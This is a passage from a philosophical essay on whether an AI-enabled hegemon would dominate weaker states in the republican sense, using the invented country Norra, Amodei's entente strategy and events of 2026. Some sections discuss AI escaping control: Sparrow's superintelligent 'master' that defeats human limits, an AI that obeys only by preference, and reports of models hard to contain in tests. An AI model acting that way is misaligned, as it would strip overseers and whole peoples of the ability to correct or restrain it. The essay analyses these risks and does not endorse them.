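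Pettit's position is hard to place. He has said that a state should *promote* freedom as non-domination and not just *honour* it, which seems to allow sacrificing some people's freedom to produce more freedom overall. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky objected that this ignores the separateness of persons, the idea that one person's gain doesn't make up for another's loss. McBride thinks the objection fails because Pettit is concerned with the freedom of distinct individuals and doesn't add it up as utilitarians add up welfare. In McBride's reading, Pettit relies on people's equal standing as an absolute constraint. That fits the eyeball test well but, as McBride says, it leaves little for "promoting" to mean.

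Even the minimizer's verdict doesn't support the claim that whoever accepts some domination must accept more. She prefers the hegemon because there is *less* domination under it. If the rivalries had accounted for only 30, she would have rejected the hegemon. She should also reject it if the states could sign an arms treaty that removed 30 from the rivalries and added nothing, since the treaty would reduce the total by 30, while the hegemon reduces it by only 10.

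The figure of 2 also looks too low. Neo-republicans measure domination by what a power's holder could do, however well it behaves, and a hegemon strong enough to stop 20 states from threatening one another could probably do a great deal to each of them. It might interfere very little and still add 10 units of domination to each state, or 200 in total, four times as much as the rivalries involved. Pettit's benevolent despot, who frees his subjects from one another but dominates them all himself, presents the same problem.

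Gädeke also objects to such trades in *The Domination of States*, arguing that arbitrary power does not become non-arbitrary just because someone shows that it serves a greater good. The minimizer could agree, since she already counts the hegemon's 40 as domination and thinks it worth accepting. Gädeke adds that the effects of domination are much harder to predict than those of a single intervention, because domination outlasts its original purpose. For example, the rivalries might have faded in ten years anyway, while the hegemon remained.

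### Naming a relevant difference

Someone who accepts one power but rejects a greater one should be able to name a relevant difference between them. Crossing a threshold can be such a difference, but only if there is a reason for the threshold besides the result it produces. Otherwise anyone could defend any preference by drawing a line between the two cases.

Suppose a foreign minister has long accepted an ally's having 55 units of power over her country, on some scale, and now objects to a rival's having 57. When someone accuses her of inconsistency, she says the limit is 56. Her threshold is ad hoc, because her only reason for it is that it falls between the two figures.

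She might instead say that a people must be able to refuse a treaty without its hospitals running out of medicine. Her reason could be that citizens do not control their government's decisions if it can't refuse anything without serious harm to the country. She can give this reason without mentioning the rival, and it applies to other cases, including ones she would rather not discuss. If the ally supplies most of the country's medicine and could stop at will, then by her principle, the ally's power is objectionable too. To make an exception for allies, she would need a separate reason, such as that the ally has agreed to a court that could stop it from cutting off supplies.

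A threshold is more credible if somebody proposed it before the dispute arose. Pettit based the eyeball test on equal standing among citizens, without any particular conflict between states in mind. It is therefore a better candidate than the minister's 56, although it depends on local standards of good reason and so could too easily permit familiar powers. A late proposal can still be good, since people often discover what they care about only when they are about to lose it, but the proposer should then be willing to accept what it implies in other cases.

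The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on toleration describes a similar danger in the slogan "no toleration of the intolerant", since people have often called a group intolerant out of their own one-sidedness. The entry argues that a limit to toleration needs a justification, against critics who conclude that every limit is arbitrary. Powerful states can similarly abuse the word "domination" by applying it only to their rivals. That is a reason to ask what their principle is and check whether they apply it to themselves.

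Lazar warns against simply dismissing awkward examples of "cheap" domination. A theorist who says that some powers are too minor to count must explain what makes them minor. Otherwise, she could dismiss any power she happens to be used to.

People who argue from a smaller power to a greater one must also give reasons, showing that whatever made the smaller power acceptable applies to the greater one. In the case of the river, they would have to show that wells could replace nine-tenths of the country's water, or that flood control required every new dam, since the government's acceptance of the first dam establishes neither.

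### Theories with and without a stopping point

A theory has a stopping point if it identifies an amount of domination that nobody may impose, whatever good would come of it. A threshold that works as a constraint provides one. Pettit's theory of relations among citizens probably has such a threshold, if McBride is right about the role of equality in it. Gädeke's view of states is stricter, since she rejects compensation as a justification for dominating any state. The argument from present toleration has little force against her view, because she doesn't think the present domination of states is justified either.

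Lovett's minimizing theory sets no limit on how much domination can be accepted, since a large enough reduction elsewhere could outweigh a hegemon's domination of one small people, however severe. Laborde's and Shapiro's thresholds mark what to deal with first. Such a list of priorities doesn't by itself forbid anyone to create one grave case of domination in order to end two, nor does it permit the milder cases, which are only to be dealt with later. McCammon's threshold marks where domination begins, so a power below it gives no grounds for complaint, but he would need a further principle to say how much domination above it is too much.

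Pettit is less clear about domination that falls below his threshold. In his 2026 paper, he writes that domination which leaves people's basic liberties in place is "not a bad, or not so grievous a bad". If it is not bad at all, people have nothing to tolerate until domination crosses the threshold. If it is only less bad, they have a mild complaint from the start, and anyone who increases the domination should have a reason. The second reading fits better with his view that any degree of domination reduces freedom somewhat.

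A theorist can also do without thresholds. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, asks whether it matters that anything is just, or only that some things are juster than others. He points out that a ranking would be enough to choose well among the available options. A theorist who only ranks dominations can still refuse to go from 30 to 90 whenever staying at 30 is possible, because 90 is worse. She doesn't need to call 30 acceptable.

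So the lack of a stopping point doesn't commit a theorist to accepting more domination for no benefit. But she can't rule out 90 in advance. She would choose it if the only alternative were 95, and she would have to consider it if she were offered a large enough benefit in exchange. A theorist with a constraint could refuse the exchange, though she too may have no good option when every available choice breaches the constraint.

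### The argument in reverse

If two powers differ only in degree, someone who is certain that the greater one is wrong can conclude that the smaller one is wrong too. The supposed similarity doesn't determine which judgment to change.

People have drawn opposite lessons from a single comparison before, as when nineteenth-century Americans compared wage workers with slaves. In the 1850s the Virginian writer George Fitzhugh defended slavery partly by arguing that free workers in the North were worse off than slaves. Later in the century, American labour republicans used the language of mastery to condemn wage labour. A writer in the *Journal of United Labor*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a worker without land or tools cannot produce anything "without giving himself a boss, or master".

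The labour republicans' direction of argument is usually the safer one, because few claims in political morality are more certain than that slavery is wrong, whereas people's comfort with ordinary employment may owe much to habit. Lazar observes that entrenched domination can easily seem like common sense, especially to those who benefit from it.

The reverse argument works only if the smaller power shares the feature that makes the greater one wrong. The power to levy the penny tax in Priestley's complaint about the American colonies did share it, because Parliament could have used the same power to take the colonists' last penny. If some outside authority had reliably limited Parliament to one penny a year, the colonists would have had a much weaker complaint. Similarly, an investor with 52 per cent of a company's shares can do things that one with 30 per cent can't, so someone who objects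 to the majority shareholder's control needn't object to every shareholder.

Two powers can also be wrong for the same reason without being equally wrong. A critic might hold that a neighbour's control over a tenth of a country's water is a minor injustice and that control over nine-tenths would be a grave one. She could then campaign against the new dams first and tolerate the old one while removing it would mean a war. She would be inconsistent only if she denied that the people downstream had a complaint about the old dam, or if she lost interest in it once someone found a peaceful way to share control of its gates.

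## Which thresholds AI hegemony would cross

Anyone who tolerates today's great powers but objects to an AI hegemon has to name a relevant difference between them. That difference should be something weaker peoples have now and would lose under the hegemon.

Norra is an invented democratic country of ten million people, with good hospitals, a small army and no AI industry. Its strongest ally could already wreck its economy or overrun it. Now suppose the ally's AI systems pull three years ahead of everybody else's. They do most of the ally's weapons design, military planning and scientific research, though officials still decide what to use them for. No other state or coalition can effectively check the ally any longer, so it has become an AI hegemon.

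Any estimate of how much a three-year lead in AI would matter is a guess. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that a country that far behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. His *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) compares a conflict between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. If he is badly wrong, a lead in AI may never produce a hegemon.

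### The same ally before and after

A great power usually interferes in ways everyone notices, such as closing its market to Norra's fish, freezing the accounts of Norra's banks or sending troops. An AI hegemon could also interfere in choices inside Norra that a blockade can't reach. Amodei thinks that sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system in the world and interpret the data it found, and that an AI companion that had learned about its users over years could reshape their opinions. He worries mostly about autocracies, but any state that led in AI would have the same means. Misrepresenting someone's options counts as interference, so a hegemon that misled Norra's voters about a referendum would be interfering in their choice.

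Milder versions of this power already exist. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that the algorithms behind advertising and social media let company executives and foreign parties influence elections without answering to voters. States struggle to hold these companies to account because the companies operate across borders and innovate faster than regulators can respond.

The exposed choices would also be more important, because Norra's hospitals, power grid and tax office would probably come to rely on the hegemon's models. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Losing a model is a nuisance while other companies sell a similar one, but it would be a disaster if doctors could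 no longer diagnose anyone without it. The government's legal power over access would be the same in both cases.

Norra's *cost of exit* depends mainly on how good the next-best supplier is. If another country's models were six months behind and Norra could run copies on its own machines, it could leave the ally without much harm. If the alternatives were three years behind, leaving might mean losing patients whom the hegemon's doctors could cure. Leaving could become harder every year even if the hegemon did nothing, as it does for Lazar's stay-at-home wife, because Norra's engineers and doctors would lose the skills they had stopped using.

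The biggest change would be in the *outside checks*. At present, the ally has to reckon with rivals that might take Norra's side, other allies that make things it needs, and countries with nuclear weapons. Suppose the ally would gain 10 by seizing Norra's fishing grounds, and that ten other countries could each cost it 2 by closing their markets and withholding parts. Together they could cost it 20, so it leaves Norra alone. But every year its AI finds substitutes for some of what it buys from them, and their leverage shrinks by a tenth. After six years they could still cost it 10.6, but after seven they could cost it only 9.6, which is less than it would gain from the seizure. If two of the ten refused to join in, the cost would fall below the gain after five years. These invented numbers illustrate how a gradual decline in leverage can remove a check altogether in a particular year.

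Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would deter a state with powerful AI, which might find and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. Such a state might also take over another country so gradually that there was never an obvious moment to retaliate. He grants that perhaps none of this is feasible. Even a moderate chance that he is right would weaken the deterrent.

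Norra would also lose a protection it may never have noticed, which is that an ally needs thousands of soldiers and clerks to occupy a country, and some of them might refuse. La Boétie's despot depended on his subjects in the same way. Amodei points out that the need for humans to carry out orders limits how repressive autocracies can be, and AI would remove that limit. He also worries about democracies, since a handful of people might be able to run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. The hegemon's own citizens would therefore lose a check on their government too.

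*Usable contestation* would change least, because Norra has so little of it now. Few bodies can overrule a great power, and Norra's complaints mostly work when somebody stronger might back them. If nobody could back them, Norra would still be free to complain, but the hegemon would have no reason to listen.

So more of Norra's choices, and weightier ones, would be exposed to the hegemon. Norra would also find it harder to exit the relationship, have weaker outside checks to protect it, and be no better able to contest what the hegemon does. The hegemon could still do everything to Norra that it could do when it was only a great power. A partial ordering is therefore enough to show that Norra would be more dominated than before. This would be harder to show for a country that the hegemon had rescued from a brutal neighbour.

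### Fear and deference

Norrans would fail the eyeball test even if the hegemon had never harmed anyone. Only its good will would protect them, so they would have good reason to fear it.

A defender of the hegemon could reply that checks need not come from other states. Suppose the hegemon's supreme court let Norrans sue, and its government always obeyed the court. This would restrain individual officials, and it might make the hegemon's power non-arbitrary on Lovett's early view, which holds that public rules are enough. But the hegemon's people could amend its constitution, and Norrans would have no vote on it. Norrans would be like subjects whose rulers have written down their own privileges. On Pettit's view, then, hegemony as such crosses this threshold, while on Lovett's early view a hegemon bound by rules that were very hard to change might not.

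The eyeball test is less useful for distinguishing hegemony from the present. A people on the border of a hostile great power already has excellent reason to fear it, so anyone who uses the test against a future hegemon has to admit that such a people has a complaint now. Hegemony would increase the number of peoples who fail the test from some to all those outside the hegemon, including the citizens of countries that are now great powers.

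Pettit's straight-talk test makes an exception for obstacles that nobody can remedy. If a hegemon's lead became permanent and no institution could offset it, the lead might fall under this exception, and the weaker peoples would count as free because their position was hopeless. Pettit surely doesn't intend this. A republican could avoid this result by also asking whether anyone could have prevented the obstacle. An AI hegemony that does not yet exist can still be prevented, so the exception gives nobody a reason to allow it.

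### Basic capabilities

A hegemon would almost certainly have the power over basic capabilities that Laborde wants to tackle first, since it is hard to imagine a state with a decisive lead being unable to disable another country's water supply. If her threshold is about exposure to such power, hegemony crosses it even if the hegemon never uses the power. But powerful states already have this power over some poor countries. A country that relies on one donor for food crossed the threshold long ago, while Norra would be crossing it for the first time.

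If the threshold is actual deprivation, only a cruel or careless hegemon would cross it. A generous one might do a great deal of good. Amodei guesses in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. People in a country that received these benefits would be healthier, but also more vulnerable to a supplier who could withdraw them.

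A republican should take both the medicine's benefit and the exposure seriously. Laborde's threshold gives her reason to attend to this kind of dependence early, but not to refuse a vaccine. She would do better to ask whether the country could make the vaccine itself, which would keep the benefit and remove most of the supplier's power.

### The last coalition

Another possible threshold is the point at which no coalition can impose costs large enough to restrain the strongest state. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* defines an AI hegemon in almost these terms, though it counts companies as well as states, so hegemony crosses this threshold by definition.

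The reasons for drawing the line where a coalition can no longer act against the hegemon don't depend on the definition. Weak states have few courts or inspectors to turn to, so the chance that others will combine against a strong state gives them some of the protection that citizens get from the law. Pettit was advising weak states to work together long before anyone worried about AI hegemony. Losing this protection is also unusually hard to reverse. While a coalition can still act, people can hope to correct other abuses of power, but afterwards every correction needs the hegemon's permission.

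The same essay uses the idea of *escape velocity* to explain how a state might cross this line. An actor reaches escape velocity when it passes the point where its power sustains itself before the actors it threatens can recognize the danger, coordinate and respond. Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan all succeeded at first because they moved faster than their opponents could combine. When their expansion slowed, even enemies as bitter as the United States and the Soviet Union had time to join forces. On this account, a transition to superintelligence that took decades would give China and middle-sized countries time to combine, but a very fast one would probably make the United States a hegemon.

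The last-coalition threshold is the best candidate for a principled stopping point, because a hegemon would cross it and most of today's great powers do not. But Lovett and Pettit answered Simpson that a crowd that might one day form has no power over anyone, and by the same standard, a coalition that might one day form restrains no one. So the threshold has to refer to coalitions that are ready to act, such as an alliance with a treaty and a joint command.

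Applied strictly, this means some peoples long ago lost the last coalition that would protect them. If nobody would fight or pay to protect a small state from its neighbour, that state already lives under a local hegemon. Poland was in this position when the three powers around it agreed to divide it. Anyone who objects to AI hegemony on this ground should also object to these local cases, but can still say that a global version is worse because no outside power would remain that might later decide to help.

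### Decisions that nobody can follow

People can challenge a decision only if they can find out what it is and judge the reasons for it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government all assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, an assumption nobody stated because it had always been true.

Rost tests it on an imagined AI that far exceeds any human institution but has only a limited public role, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. Humans may overrule or dissolve the AI, and must reauthorize it at regular intervals. He also assumes the AI is at least trying to do its job. He applies six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, non-domination, a limited mandate and resilience when things go wrong.

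Four of the six fail because of the gap in ability itself. Better institutions might fix two of these, the tendency of the AI's mandate to grow and the danger of relying on a single system. Rost thinks we need new theory for legitimacy and non-domination. Pettit wants people to be able to contest power, but it isn't clear what contesting it would mean against a party that outperformed them at everything, including argument.

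His comparison with central banks explains why this differs from ordinary expertise. A central bank may be hard to understand, but legislators can still question its governor and eventually replace him, so one check can fail while the others work. With a vastly superior AI, every check depends on the overseers' ability to judge what it has done, so they all weaken together. Rosa, the stallholder with the revoked licence, could turn to a newspaper when the council gave no reasons, but that wouldn't help if the reporters couldn't follow the reasons either.

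Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that people can't understand. In a 2016 Wisconsin case, judges used a program called COMPAS to assess defendants' risk of reoffending, and its developer kept the method secret. The state's supreme court allowed this as long as judges received warnings about the tool's limits. A law could have forced the company to publish its method, a fairly simple statistical model, but legislation can't make people understand reasoning that their minds can't follow.

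One could object that Rost's result is built in, since he takes his requirements from democratic theory and applies them to something he has defined as incomprehensible. He replies that the same requirements give mixed results for real institutions, so they aren't rigged to condemn everything. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that people need to follow an authority's reasoning. Patients, for example, trust surgeons because of their results. Rost answers that people would need an independent way to judge the results, and a superior AI could influence the measures they used.

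He also concedes that several AIs that checked one another might do better than one. If a state such as Norra had its own AI, perhaps a year behind, it could use it to examine and explain the hegemon's proposals. Norrans' ability to challenge decisions would then depend partly on the gap between the two AIs, which might be much smaller than the gap between an AI and a person.

Hegemony by itself does not cross this threshold. If the hegemon's foreign minister told Norrans that she wanted their fishing grounds, they would understand her but be unable to do anything about it. Two equally strong states could also cross the threshold without any hegemony, if both followed systems that nobody understood. A hegemon would cross it if its officials left decisions to such a system, or always took advice that they couldn't evaluate. Amodei imagines a "virtual Bismarck", an AI that gives a government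 brilliant advice on strategy. A minister who followed it blindly would understand no better than the Norrans why their fishing grounds mattered.

### An AI as master

In the cases so far, a state dominates people by using AI. The philosopher Robert Sparrow considers a case in which the AI itself dominates them. He starts from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many researchers have responded to this kind of danger by trying to make future AI friendly. Sparrow argues that their success would not solve the problem, because humans would still be in the position of pets, even if their owners were kind.

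Sparrow applies the case of the kindly slaveholder to a machine. A superintelligent AI that wished us well might interfere only when it was good for us, or even ask what we wanted and then do it. But if we couldn't stop it from doing otherwise, we would have our freedom only as long as it let us. Researchers who worry about superintelligence generally assume that such an AI could defeat human attempts to limit its power. If they are right, there would be no external check on it. We would also have reason to flatter it, as dogs try to please the people who feed them. Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, a concern for freedom gives us strong reason to halt the research that might produce it.

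Sparrow argues that a guarantee that an AI will never want to harm us isn't enough, because the AI could still harm us if it wanted to. Its design would have to make the wish impossible. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and wonders whether something that could not change its aims would be a genuine agent. Fixed aims would also be dangerous if the AI's makers had got them slightly wrong.

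Pettit's theory leaves more room for this reply than Sparrow suggests. An AI incapable of forming a hostile intention seems to fit Pettit's exception for disabling inner obstacles better than any human master could. But it would be hard to tell such an AI from one that had merely behaved well so far.

Theorists also disagree about whether an AI can dominate anyone. Hamilton cites Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that algorithms have no will of their own and so cannot be dominating agents, though they may transmit the will of the people who make them. This is plausible for a program that sorts loan applications, but less so for a system that pursues goals over months and adapts its plans when someone gets in its way, since neo-republicans treat states as agents for much the same reasons.

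Who dominates Norra therefore depends on who controls the AI. If the hegemon's officials can reliably direct it and switch it off, the state dominates Norra and the AI is its tool. If the AI obeys only because it prefers to, Norrans depend on the good will of both the officials and the AI. The officials and the hegemon's other citizens would also depend on the AI's good will, so it would dominate them too. Making the AI reliably controllable would free the hegemon's citizens from its power, but would leave Norrans under the power of whoever gave it orders.

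### The defence of a democratic coalition

The best-known case for seeking a decisive lead comes from Amodei's 2024 essay. He proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". The coalition would secure its supply of chips, deny them to adversaries, and use AI to achieve military superiority. It would also offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually its worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain.

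His 2026 essays strengthen the argument. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so whoever leads may be able to increase the lead. Defences against hostile AI would need AI of comparable power. A balance between several AI powers might keep them from conquering each other, but each could still repress its own people permanently, much as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential* consists of sovereign states that share chips and economic benefits, defend one another, and reject the use of AI for repression. Countries that meet the standards may join, and ideally the whole world would.

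A defender of the coalition could add that its members would bind themselves with enforceable treaties and give up their lead once the danger had passed. This proposal is serious, and it may be decisive for someone who expects an autocracy to win otherwise. An autocratic hegemon would dominate other peoples and leave its own people with no prospect of ever controlling their state. A republican can accept the coalition as the lesser evil without thinking that its power is harmless.

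But the comparison has to include every available option. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark says that some people privately call this strategy "hegemony", and argues that it is fundamentally flawed and against America's security interests. If states could agree to limit the most dangerous AI, the coalition would no longer be the lesser evil. Amodei is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI, with biological weapons as a possible exception. The defence depends on this scepticism, which may be justified but is a judgment about diplomacy that could change.

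The *shared benefits* do less than they seem to. A free vaccine with no conditions is a reward that people can refuse, so it leaves their freedom intact. But the coalition would also aim to make the costs of staying outside clear, and the 2024 essay describes countries that accept the bargain partly to avoid fighting a superior foe. Norra would lose the option of staying outside in safety. That is a penalty, and it interferes with any country that the coalition has no right to coerce. (A state that wants to invade its neighbours or crush its own people has no sovereign liberty to do so, and can hardly complain.)

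*Binding commitments* would help more, but they create a dilemma for the defence. Suppose the coalition splits its largest data centres among six members, so that running the most powerful models requires the cooperation of four. If the arrangement works, no single member is a hegemon, but the coalition as a whole still is one in relation to outside countries, unless some of them share that control. The coalition still dominates outsiders if they can't enforce its promises, and if they can, it is no longer a hegemon, at least in the matters that the promises cover.

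Formal rights to object may also be weaker than they look. Rost describes the European Union's "yellow card", which lets national parliaments force the European Commission to reconsider a proposed law. In 2012 twelve parliaments used it against a proposal on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among member governments. It could have gone ahead after the review. A procedure like this protects small members best when someone powerful agrees with them.

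A lead in AI might also be short-lived, and brief power is usually less dominating than lasting power. The Roman Senate, for example, could appoint a dictator for at most six months to deal with an emergency. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, won his war in sixteen days and resigned at once. According to Rost, the arrangement worked because the dictator's advantage was limited, he lived among people who expected him to step down, and he would have suffered for refusing. A state with a decisive lead in AI would face weaker pressure to give up its power in all three respects.

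Amodei also doesn't consistently promise in the 2024 essay that the lead will end. He hopes that democracies can turn their AI superiority into a durable advantage, and calls the result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. An advantage cannot be excused as temporary if its holders hope to make it permanent. The defence would be more convincing if it named the date or event that would end the lead, and if other countries had the means to enforce that limit before the lead became decisive.

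### Outside checks in late 2026

No state yet fits the definition of an AI hegemon. Amodei ranks China second to the United States in AI, though several years behind in producing advanced chips in large quantities. Whether weaker countries could restrain a state that pulled further ahead depends on what they can observe, what they have agreed to and what they control.

Observation is getting harder. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (2026), written for the US news site Axios, Mills cites more than two dozen sources who said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Employees are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI told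 Mills its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

It may well be right to hold back a dangerous model. But if the strongest models stay inside a few American companies, other governments can't judge the size of the lead by testing the models on sale, and their citizens can't use the strongest ones to keep up. If the leading government relied on an AI it couldn't contain, the AI might also become that government's master.

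Governments have begun to agree on some matters. On 21 September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, though France did not sign (Le Monde Informatique, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*). France then hosted its own declaration on 9 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, first counted six countries and ten companies among its supporters. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

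The declaration would give Norra only part of what it needs to contest a decision. Its signatories support rapid alerts about serious incidents and agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations, so other countries would get some notice and some reasons. Developers promise to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build ways to shut down their models. No international body could hear Norra's complaint or overrule a leading state, and that state would face no penalty for ignoring the complaint. National authorities would oversee the developers, so a hegemon's officials would judge its own companies. Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no common limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks effective enforcement.

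Computing power could provide a stronger check, because a country that can train and run comparable AI has less need to plead. On 30 November the EU's special envoy for industrial AI presented a blueprint for catching up (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth*, 2026). It aims for Europe to have 15 per cent of the world's computing capacity by 2030 (Cuomo, *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030*, 2026). A group that included the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had proposed the same target in September (Stanciuc, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*, 2026).

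The timing is a problem because the envoy gives Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). That period ends between late 2027 and mid-2028, at least a year and a half before the target date. A 15 per cent share might also be too small for Europe to match the leader, although Europe wouldn't need to do so to make Norra's exit much easier. Models that were a few months behind and ran on European machines might be enough.

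The Netherlands and Japan, which both signed the Paris declaration, already control something a leading state needs: they make machines that the most advanced chip factories cannot easily replace. Together they could probably do serious harm to any state that wanted to keep its lead, but the declaration contains no plan to do so. By Lovett and Pettit's standard, they have the material means to act as a coalition but are not yet one. Their leverage will last only until the leading state's AI helps it build the machines itself.
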